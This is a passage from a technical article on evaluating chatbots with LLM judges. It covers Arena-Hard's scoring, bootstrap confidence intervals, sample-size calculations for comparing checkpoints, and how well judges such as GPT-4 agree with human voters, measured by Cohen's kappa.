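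The judge has changed too, but the project's code and documentation differ on which one is standard. According to Yorke, the code uses GPT-4.1 by default, while the documentation lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an option for people who use OpenAI's API. A published "Arena-Hard v2.0 score" could come from either judge, so a paper that reports one should name the judge and say whether style control was applied.

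Yorke checked that the official procedure could be reproduced. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and style control applied, GPT-4.1 mini scored 48.0%, close to the project's published 48.6%. Outcomes on individual prompts were less reproducible. Rerunning the same judge changed 21.2% of them, mostly to or from a tie, but the changes largely cancelled out in the total.

Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a page that collects published results, lists these scores from September 2025:

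| Model | Arena-Hard v2.0 score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B after further training with a method called RLBFF | 55.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 54.2 |
| o3-mini (baseline) | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.0 |

These models are now old, and the list omits the judge used for each score. The two Qwen3-32B rows show a typical use of the benchmark, which is to measure what a training method adds to a model. An entry from January 2026 does the same, comparing trained versions with a base model that scored 14% on the hard prompts and 13.7% on creative writing.

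Other work in 2026 uses the benchmark to study the judging process. Yorke kept the answers fixed and varied the judge's instructions. To find out which models make good baselines, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five open-weight judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 8B, make more than 850,000 comparisons with Arena-Hard's prompt.

### Requests that the filter removes

BenchBuilder's first step removed multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, so a version 0.1 score does not directly measure performance on either. A model could score well and still lose track of a conversation in the second turn, which MT-Bench does test. Li and colleagues attribute these gaps to a shortage of multi-turn data and to the research team's main language.

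The seven qualities narrow the benchmark further. A prompt needs at least six of them, and the seven include both problem-solving and technical accuracy. MT-Bench's request for a travel post about Hawaii needs neither, so it could have at most five and would fail. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the list may favour technical subjects. The creative-writing prompts in version 2.0 fill part of this gap, but simple factual questions, small talk and much everyday advice would still fail the original filter. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled a sample of 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and 82% had fewer than six of the qualities.

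## Deciding whether a difference in scores is real

On version 0.1 of Arena-Hard, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 55.7%. The benchmark contains 500 prompts, and another 500 of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores. A developer who sees a gap like this between two checkpoints needs to know whether it would persist with different prompts, and then whether people would see the same difference as the judge.

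### Bootstrap intervals

Bootstrapping estimates how much a score depends on chance without collecting new prompts. A program samples the existing judgments with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, so some judgments appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the score on that sample and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Li and colleagues ran 100 rounds, which gave intervals of 57.9% to 62.9% for Claude 3 Opus and 52.8% to 58.4% for Llama 3.1 70B.

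With only 100 bootstrap rounds, the two or three most extreme samples on each side determine the ends of the interval, so more rounds are better. Yorke ran 20,000 and resampled whole prompts, keeping the judgments from both answer orders together. Resampling them separately would treat two judgments of the same answers as independent evidence, which usually makes the interval too narrow.

The difference between two scores can be real even when their intervals overlap, as the two above do between 57.9% and 58.4%. For both true scores to lie in that overlap, one model must have scored too high and the other too low. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(2.5² + 2.8²), or about 3.8 points. The difference is 4.7 ± 3.8 points, which excludes zero.

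*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends calculating an interval for the difference between two models' scores from the differences on each item. A prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and subtracting the two results on each prompt removes this shared variation. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, because they were often miscalibrated in simulations. This warning applies to MT-Bench, which has 80 questions.

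### Separability, agreement and the Brier score

Li and colleagues used bootstrap intervals to compare whole benchmarks. They took 20 models from Chatbot Arena's April 2024 ranking, which form 190 pairs, and calculated three measures.

*Separability* is the share of pairs of models whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (77.2% to 81.3%) and GPT-4o mini (72.4% to 76.8%) would count as separated. The measure is strict, since Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B would not count as separated even though their difference is probably real. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs (166 of 190), MT-Bench separated 22.6% (43 of 190), and Chatbot Arena's human votes separated 85.8%.

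A benchmark with high separability can still rank models in the wrong order. The team also built two benchmarks, each from 500 randomly chosen Chatbot Arena prompts, and judged every prompt once. These separated 74.7% and 76.3% of model pairs, not far below Arena-Hard's 80.5% under the same conditions. But they often put confidently separated models in the wrong order. Their Spearman correlations with the human ranking were only 64.7% and 72.5%, compared with 94.7% for Arena-Hard. Spearman correlation compares models' positions in two rankings, and is 100% for identical orders and around zero for unrelated ones.

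*Agreement with confidence* compares a benchmark's ranking with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. If the benchmark clearly separates two models, the pair scores 1 when Chatbot Arena clearly ranks them in the same order, −1 when it clearly ranks them in the opposite order, and 0 when its votes can't separate them. A pair that the benchmark can't separate also scores 0. The average score was 90.9% for Arena-Hard and 26.6% for MT-Bench. An average over all pairs can't exceed separability, but both figures do, so the calculation must have left out some pairs, probably those that the human votes don't separate.

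The *pair-rank Brier score* uses probabilities instead of a yes-or-no test. The bootstrap samples show how often one model scores below another, which gives a predicted probability $\hat{P}$ that it is the worse one. The outcome $O$ is 1 if the human ranking agrees that it is worse and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum (\hat{P}-O)^2$$

and lower is better. Suppose one benchmark gives a 60% chance that B is worse than A, and another gives 90%. If people also rank B lower, the scores are 0.16 and 0.01. If they rank B higher, the scores are 0.36 and 0.81, so the second benchmark pays more for its misplaced confidence. A benchmark that always gave 50% would score 0.25. Arena-Hard scored 0.069 and MT-Bench 0.09. The gap is much smaller than for separability because a benchmark gets credit for leaning the right way even when the intervals overlap.

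### Where the 98.6% comes from

The Arena-Hard paper's abstract gives a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings. This is the highest of several results, which differ in which human ranking they compare against and whether they use style control.

| Human ranking | Style control | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Agreement with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | None | 93.2% | 0.800 | 90.9% |
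| Hard English prompts | None | 96.7% | 0.874 | 98.6% |
| Hard English prompts | Human ranking only | 94.9% | 0.853 | 94.4% |
| Hard English prompts | Both rankings | 98.6% | 0.937 | 98.6% |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For 20 models, a tau of 0.80 means that 171 pairs are in the same order and 19 are reversed.

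It is reasonable to compare a benchmark of hard prompts with votes on hard prompts. But the first row is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know how Chatbot Arena's users would rank models overall, and for anyone who reports scores without style control.

All four rows use GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. When other models were the judge, the Spearman correlation with the overall English ranking was 95.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 77.0% for Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% for Llama 3 70B. Separability varied much less, from 81.6% to 87.4% across the four judges. A judge can therefore produce narrow confidence intervals and still rank models differently from people.

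Newer judges also differ. On version 2.0's hard prompts, Yorke found that replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved GPT-4.1 mini's score by 0.18 points, while switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered it by 3.97. A model's rank can also shift when the same judge is run again. Three runs on the same day, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and nothing changed, placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Its raw score varied by only 1.2 points, but several neighbouring models were within about two points of it.

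### A weaker match on newer models

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five judges compare 22 models on Arena-Hard version 2.0 and found much less agreement with people. They used each model in turn as the baseline and compared the resulting rankings with Arena's scores from September 2025. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.32 with o3 as the baseline to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. A tau of 0.48 means that about 74% of pairs of models were in the same order as in the human ranking, compared with an expected 50% for a random order.

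Part of the apparent fall from 93.2% comes from the change of statistic, because Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same rankings. The fair comparison is with the 0.80 in the first row of the table.

The choice of baseline can't account for most of the remaining gap, because tau was only 0.495 when DeepSeek-V3 compared every pair of models directly, without a baseline. Switching judges doesn't close the gap either. In the same all-pairs test, tau for the five judges ranged from 0.333 for Qwen3 8B to 0.514 for GPT-OSS 120B, which is far below 0.80. The spread of 0.181 between judges is no larger than the effect of the baseline, since the best and worst baselines differed by 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. All five judges are open-weight models, and a stronger commercial judge might have done better.

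This is probably due in large part to the newer models being closer in strength. The 2024 list ran from GPT-4-Turbo down to Vicuna-33B, which won 8.6% of its weighted games against the baseline, and almost any sensible judge can order models that far apart. The newer list consists mostly of strong models from 2024 and 2025, such as o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The human ranking of such close models is also less certain, so noise in the votes may explain some of the reversed pairs.

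The human ranking and the benchmark also measured somewhat different things. The ranking covered all of Arena's text prompts, while the benchmark has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative ones. In 2024, switching to human votes on hard prompts raised tau from 0.800 to 0.874. The judge's verdicts also had no style control. In 2024, adding it to the verdicts raised tau from 0.853 to 0.937 when the human ranking already had it. The age of the prompts seems a weaker explanation, since version 2.0 was only a few months old when the team collected the Arena scores. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so their shares of the gap are unknown. Whatever the cause, the 2024 correlations are a poor guide to how well Arena-Hard orders today's leading models.

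### Baselines that waste comparisons

The baseline also affects how much a developer learns from each judgment. Comparing two models with a baseline helps to tell them apart only if they get different verdicts. If the baseline is o3 and it beats both models by the same margin on a prompt, that prompt doesn't help to show which of them is better. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts.

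Suppose 20 models answer a prompt, and a judge can only declare that each wins or loses against the baseline. If ten win and ten lose, 100 (10 × 10) of the 190 pairs of models get different verdicts. If only two win, the number falls to 36 (2 × 18). It is also low when the baseline is very weak, because nearly every model wins. Arena-Hard's five-step scale helps a little, since it also distinguishes a slight loss from a heavy one.

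Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the share of comparisons with different verdicts the baseline's informativeness. Informativeness was 45.5% for o3, the strongest model, and 50.9% for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest. o3-mini, version 2.0's standard baseline for hard prompts, had the highest value, 61.1%. That result holds for models of 2025, but today's leading models probably beat o3-mini on most prompts, so a developer comparing them needs a stronger baseline.

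A short trial can identify a poor baseline. Informativeness estimated from ten prompts and at least three models correlated at more than 0.86 with informativeness on the full benchmark. The trial is worth running before adding more baselines. A randomly chosen baseline gave an average tau of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, while o3 gave 0.82, and adding baselines to the random choice raised tau by less than that 0.10 difference.

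### How many prompts a small difference needs

To compare two checkpoints, A and B, the sign test uses only the decisive prompts, which are those on which they get different verdicts. If the checkpoints are equally good, each should get the better verdict on about half of these prompts. The test checks whether A's share is too far above half to be due to chance.

Suppose A's true share is 55%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many decisive prompts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting this edge, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The usual approximation, with $p$ as A's share, is

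$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

where 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% chance. For $p$ = 0.55, the top line is about 1.241. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives 617 prompts.

Since only some prompts are decisive, the benchmark must be larger than this:

| A's share of decisive prompts | Decisive prompts needed | Total if 61% are decisive | Total if 45% are decisive |
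|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Version 2.0 has 750 prompts, too few for the first row even with the best baseline. By the same formula, 750 prompts are enough to detect a share of about 56% with o3-mini as the baseline and 57% with o3. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each difference, needed 930 prompts when 54% of them were decisive, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

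These requirements are lenient because they apply to a developer who only wants to know whether A is better and accepts a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a stricter rule for human votes, with a 90% chance of detection and a test that can favour either model. The number of decisive votes needed is about 2.63 divided by the square of the margin. For a 55% share, the margin is 0.05, so about 1,050 votes are needed.

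Lee also found that 17.6% of Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes had margins of 0.10 or less. Lee argues that an inconclusive comparison often has too few votes to show a difference between the models. Benchmarks with answer keys have the same limit. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models. Seven pairs were within two percentage points, and for four of the seven the benchmark was clearly too small to establish the order.

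### Verdicts that don't follow the criteria

Using more prompts gives a more precise estimate of what a judge prefers, but doesn't show why. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges' overall verdicts on Arena-Hard follow from their own opinions on separate criteria. They had four judges compare each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They used regression to estimate how well the five criterion scores, including their squares and combinations, predicted that verdict.

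The share of unexplained variation was 26% for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% with reasoning on and up to 90% with reasoning off. The criteria also gave nearly the same rankings, with most correlations above 0.93.

Feuer and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to decide for each task how much each criterion matters, so these figures don't show that 90% of a verdict is noise. A judge that puts correctness first for a program and style first for a poem would be following its instructions, but a regression with one set of weights for all tasks would leave part of its verdicts unexplained. In two of the test settings, the scoring software also failed to read about 13% and 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores and recorded them as ties. Real differences in quality between the models can explain at least part of the correlations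 between criteria. One set of models included both GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and GPT-4 is likely to beat it on every criterion.

The study also didn't use Arena-Hard's own prompt, which doesn't require separate scores and has the judge write an answer first. The study therefore shows that some judges apply an explicit list of criteria inconsistently, and that the degree of inconsistency varies greatly by judge. It doesn't measure how well the standard Arena-Hard judge follows its instructions.

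Feuer and colleagues also argue that converting verdicts into Bradley–Terry scores hides this uncertainty, because the criteria then explain 99.8% of the variation. But each converted score averages hundreds of verdicts, so errors in individual verdicts largely cancel. With only about a dozen models and five criteria, a regression would fit closely anyway. The ranking can therefore be useful even though single verdicts are unstable, but its stability isn't evidence that they are reliable.

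There seems to be no published rebuttal. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adopts the measure and treats the unexplained share as a sign of hidden bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is not the MT-Bench paper, supports the same conclusion with a different kind of test. It kept medical conversations and answers fixed but reversed the meaning of the grading criterion, so every verdict should have flipped. Verdicts flipped in 16.8% of cases in the Gemma set and 32.2% in the LLaMA set. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. The team checked them by hand, but some of the failures to flip may still come from faulty reversals.

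### Comparing two checkpoints

If the only question is which of two checkpoints is better, the judge should compare them directly. With 750 prompts and both answer orders, this takes 1,500 judgments, while comparing each checkpoint with a baseline takes 3,000. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparison for up to three models and whenever a new method has an obvious rival.

Research on human votes gives another reason to compare related models directly. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that Bradley–Terry scores understate differences between such models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. In simulations, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate between related models to within 3 points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, however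 many the team added. LLM judges may not behave in exactly the same way, but a direct comparison avoids the problem.

A baseline is more useful when there are many checkpoints to rank, or when scores must stay comparable over several months. It should be about as strong as the checkpoints.

For a direct comparison, the steps are:

1. Choose the smallest improvement worth detecting and work out the number of prompts. A 55% share needs 617 decisive ones. In Yorke's comparison of GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini, 18.5% of prompts were ties, which would bring the total to 757. Two checkpoints may tie more often. Bakshi and colleagues found 44% ties in human votes between versions of one model, and at that rate the total is about 1,100.

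2. Generate both sets of answers with the same settings, save them, and have the judge compare each pair in both orders.

3. Average the two orders into one result per prompt, then calculate a confidence interval for the mean by resampling whole prompts. If the interval includes zero, report it as it stands and don't call the checkpoints equal.

4. Run the same judge again without changing anything, then run a judge from another company. If the winner changes, the lead is too small or too dependent on the judge to act on.

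5. Have people compare a random sample of the same answers, and use their votes to correct the result. Suppose the judge gives the new checkpoint a win rate of 55% overall. On the sample, the judge gives it 56% and people give it 53%. The judge is 3 points too generous, so the corrected win rate is 52%, with a wider interval because the correction is itself an estimate. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Arawjo recommends it because a judge's bias doesn't shrink as prompts are added, and can make a false difference look significant even when the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but a sample that small gives a very rough correction.

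6. If the two checkpoints were the best of a larger group, repeat the comparison on new prompts. Twenty equally good checkpoints form 190 pairs, and at a 5% false-alarm rate nine or ten of those pairs would show a significant difference by chance.

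## Checking the judge against human judgments

A judge can stand in for human voters only if it usually gives the same verdict they would. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties and depend on which models the voters compared.

### The MT-Bench votes

Six models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) answered all 80 MT-Bench questions. Each of the 58 human voters judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. The paper calls the voters experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, but they did not necessarily know the subject of every question.

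Voters read nearly the same instructions as GPT-4 and saw two anonymous answers. They voted on the first turn of the conversation and then on the second. They could skip up to five questions, and for some maths and reasoning questions they could look at a reference solution.

The agreement rates on the first turn were:

| Pair of judges | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing answers, and a person | 66% | 85% |
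| GPT-4 grading answers singly, and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

On the second turn, GPT-4's pairwise agreement with humans was the same as on the first, while two people agreed with each other 67% of the time with ties and 82% without. With ties included, GPT-4 was slightly above the human figure on the first turn and slightly below it on the second.

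In the figures with ties, GPT-4's verdict counts as a tie if it changed when the order of the answers was swapped. The figures without ties cover only 859 of the 1,343 first-turn votes. Together, the two rates imply that GPT-4 and the voter picked the same winner in about 54% of cases and both called a tie in about 12%. Most of their disagreements were over whether either answer was better. Only one of them called a tie in about 24% of cases, while they picked opposite winners in about 10%.

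Leaving out ties can make a poor judge look good. Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time and Claude-v1 84% when ties were left out, but only 64% and 53% when they were included. Claude-v1 often changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, which counted as a tie, so removing ties left only 48% of the votes, compared with 63% for GPT-4. An agreement rate without ties means little unless researchers also report the share of votes it covers.

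Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models were in quality. GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of votes without ties for the most closely matched pairs, and on nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The overall 85% includes easy contests such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, so a developer comparing two checkpoints can expect agreement closer to 70%.

### Did GPT-4 agree with people better than people did?

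The comparison between GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans and the 81% agreement among humans favours GPT-4 for a statistical reason. Suppose that nine in ten people prefer answer A on every question. Two randomly chosen people then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 90% of the time. The judge's agreement is higher because it never takes the minority view, not because it judges better than people do.

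Zheng and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a person agreed with the majority vote on the same question, which is the highest agreement any judge could achieve. On the first turn, this limit was 90% without ties and 81% with them. Both figures are somewhat too high because the majority includes the person's own vote. GPT-4 came close to the limit without ties (85%) but fell far below it with ties (66%).

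The team also showed voters GPT-4's explanation when their vote differed from its judgment. In the paper's example, the user asked for four headlines about bio-energy that handled its ethical dilemmas carefully, and GPT-4's explanation was that one assistant's headlines didn't mention ethics. Voters called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of the disagreements and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

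Some voters had probably missed something, as in the headline example. But a reasonable judgment isn't necessarily correct, and a fluent explanation may persuade people even when it is wrong. The experiment had no control condition in which voters read an equally fluent argument for a bad verdict, so we can't tell how many voters recognized a real mistake and how many were swayed by fluency.

### Agreement beyond chance

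Two judges who vote at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance agreement that the judges achieved. With the chance levels in the MT-Bench paper, GPT-4's kappa with human judges is (0.85 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.70 without ties and (0.66 − 0.33)/0.67 = 0.49 with them. Between two people, kappa is 0.62 without ties and about 0.44 with them. For the most closely matched models, where agreement without ties was 70%, kappa is only 0.40.

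These chance levels assume that every verdict is equally likely. The full method calculates $p_e$ from how often each judge uses each label, which matters when one label dominates. If people mark 90% of answers correct, a judge that marks every answer correct will agree with them 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so the judge's kappa is 0.

### Newer judges on the same votes

Norman and colleagues calculated kappa for 21 judges on three benchmarks, from about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench supplies human preferences. JudgeBench contains pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is wrong. RewardBench contains pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer, covering general instruction following. A selection of the results:

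| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

On MT-Bench, the judges also had "exact match" rates of 79% to 85%, which were 34 to 41 points higher than their kappas. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can't explain most of this gap. With three equally likely labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, and with two it gives 0.70. For kappa to be as low as 0.48 with 85% agreement, chance agreement would have to be about 71%.

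The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The exact-match rate leaves out every item that people called a tie, while the paper's explanation of kappa uses all three labels. With a chance level of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement, close to GPT-4's 66% with ties in 2023. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap is about what chance agreement would produce. The low kappas on MT-Bench mostly show that judges and people disagree about when two answers are equally good.

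The MT-Bench column also shows hardly any progress from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4. Kappa stayed at about 0.45, while on JudgeBench it rose from 0.31 to 0.61. This is probably because the MT-Bench voters agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of about 0.44 on the first turn and 0.50 on the second, which limits how closely any judge can match their votes. MT-Bench is still useful for identifying bad judges, but no longer for telling good ones apart.

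These results may understate what the newest models can do, because the team switched off or limited the reasoning of most models that have it.

### Preference and correctness

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The two benchmarks measure different things, and "agreement with humans" can refer to at least three standards.

A crowd vote, as on Chatbot Arena, records which answer a user liked better. The user wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted but may not know whether the answer is true. An expert vote, as in the MT-Bench study, comes from a more careful reader who didn't write the prompt. A correctness label comes from an answer key, a program's tests or a specialist, and doesn't measure whether readers liked the answer.

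*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a judge comparing two answers should first check whether each follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass these checks. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. This order suits questions with a right answer, but it helps less with a request for a poem, where style is much of what the user asked for.

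LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, tests the first of these priorities. Each pair contains one answer that follows the instruction better, so the label doesn't depend on taste. In its adversarial part, the worse answer is superficially attractive. Tan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a request to make "A salesman is giving a presentation" gender-neutral. "A salesperson is giving a presentation" does only that, while "A salesperson is conducting a slideshow" also changes what the person is doing. Of five models tested as judges on the adversarial part, the best scored 33 points higher than the worst.

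### Judges and difficult questions

JudgeBench uses 350 pairs of answers to test whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. To build it, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult exam, reasoning, maths and programming questions several times. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer to each with an incorrect one. Since the same model wrote both, a judge can't rely on differences in style.

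Tan and colleagues show two answers to a question about the capacity of a noisy communication channel with a limit on its output power. Both use the formula ½ log₂(1 + signal power/noise power). The correct answer subtracts the noise power from the output power to find the signal power, and gets 0.5 bits. The other uses the whole output power as the signal power and gets 0.7925 bits. Both look competent, so a judge has to notice the missing subtraction to tell which is correct.

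A judge passes only if it favours the correct answer in both orders, or in one order with a tie in the other. With Arena-Hard's prompt, GPT-4o passed on 56.6% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 64.3% and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, on 80.9%. GPT-4o failed on more than two pairs in five, but Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing its result as slightly better than random guessing, because a judge that guessed afresh in each order would pass only 25% of the time.

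The best judges have since improved greatly. In tests by Norman and colleagues, which used one judgment per pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%. GPT-4.1, the default judge in Arena-Hard 2.0's code, was correct only 75.1% of the time, so it is likely to give many wrong verdicts when grading difficult maths or programming answers.

A model's accuracy as a judge tends to follow its ability to solve the problem. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both figures were about 64%. But the pattern differs by subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the programming problems but judged only 64.3% of those pairs correctly, so being able to write a working program evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will find the bug in another one. GPT-4o was better at judging maths (75.0%) than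 at solving it (58.9%).

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined this link question by question. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions. One asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The payments total $21,000, so the expense is $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months the question covers, even though the company has paid only $3,000 so far. The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and had people mark each answer as correct or incorrect.

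They then separated the questions that a judge could answer from those it couldn't. The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the human graders when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

| Reference solution shown to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, it judged worse when given its own solution. Giving it a correct solution reversed most of that decline. The four other judges broadly showed the same pattern. Agreement with human judgments for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, rose from −0.08, slightly worse than chance, to 0.75.

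A model can write the reference answer, but the answer has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human solutions and 0.61 with GPT-4o solutions that people had verified, and the difference was within the margins of error. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with solutions that the team had deliberately made wrong. It is therefore reasonable to save effort by having people check a model's solutions instead of writing their own, but using unchecked solutions is risky. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of MT-Bench's 40 reference answers for maths and reasoning were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

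### How reliable are the people?

Tan and colleagues warn that people, too, may favour an answer because it is longer or sounds more plausible, especially when the question is too hard for them. JudgeBench has no human voters, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but there is better evidence on how often people disagree.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate-level annotators compare pairs of answers to 50 questions. Two annotators judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted in 14.5% of cases when the answers came from six models of varying strength, and in 33.2% when all the answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

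Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard. But the 33.2% disagreement between annotators isn't an error rate, because six answers from one model are often about equally good, so careful readers can reasonably disagree. The study also doesn't show that models are more reliable than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted with each other in only 7.2% and 25.0% of cases, but the human figures compare two different people.

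The time annotators spend on each comparison probably affects agreement too. Feng and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 7.3 minutes on each comparison in the easier set and 10.4 minutes in the harder one. Zheng and colleagues paid $20 for 20 questions, which they equated to about $35 an hour. That implies about 34 minutes for 40 votes, or less than a minute per vote. The questions and answers also differed, so the lower agreement on MT-Bench can't be attributed to speed alone. Still, the speed of the votes matters to anyone who treats them as the truth.

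Even specialists with a solution in front of them don't always agree. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, each answer was marked three times, and annotators could choose "Not Sure". Only 54% of answers were unanimously marked correct or incorrect. The team excluded the 14% that had no consensus or a consensus of "Not Sure". This makes the labels more reliable, but probably also makes the LLM judges look more accurate, because the excluded cases are likely to be hard for them too.

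### Testing a judge on one's own task

Because a judge's agreement with people varies widely by task, a published figure is a poor substitute for a test on the developer's own task. The test should use real prompts from that task and answers from the models the developer wants to compare. Pairing a strong model with a weak one would inflate the measured agreement. Two people should label each pair independently before seeing the judge's verdict. They should be able to choose a tie and should have a verified solution for any question that has one.

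This gives three kappas, one between the two people and one between the judge and each person. If all three are similar, the judge agrees with people about as well as another annotator would. If the two people hardly agree with each other, the labelling instructions need fixing first, since no judge can match conflicting labels. Reporting kappa with and without ties helps, as does reporting it separately for questions with a correct answer, because a judge may fail on those without lowering the overall kappa much.

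The sample also needs to be large enough. If chance agreement is treated as known, the 95% margin of error for kappa is approximately

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}}{1-p_e}$$

At 85% agreement and a chance level of 50%, the margin of error for kappa is ±0.20 with 50 pairs, ±0.10 with 200 and ±0.05 with 800. So 50 pairs can be enough to show that a judge is useless, but not to distinguish a kappa of 0.55 from one of 0.70. Bootstrapping whole prompts gives a more exact interval.

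Running the judge again on the same items costs less than collecting human labels, but it can't replace them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, yet their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.28 and 0.34. The answers came from a tiny, outdated model, and the judges are weak by current standards, but any judge can be consistent without being accurate, because it can make the same mistake every time.

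Swapping the order of the answers is more revealing. Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 across thirteen judges between how often a judge changed its verdict after a swap and how often it failed on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. A developer can use this test to eliminate weak judges before paying for human labels. Norman and colleagues recommend combining swaps with at least three repeat runs and two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

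### Correcting a win rate

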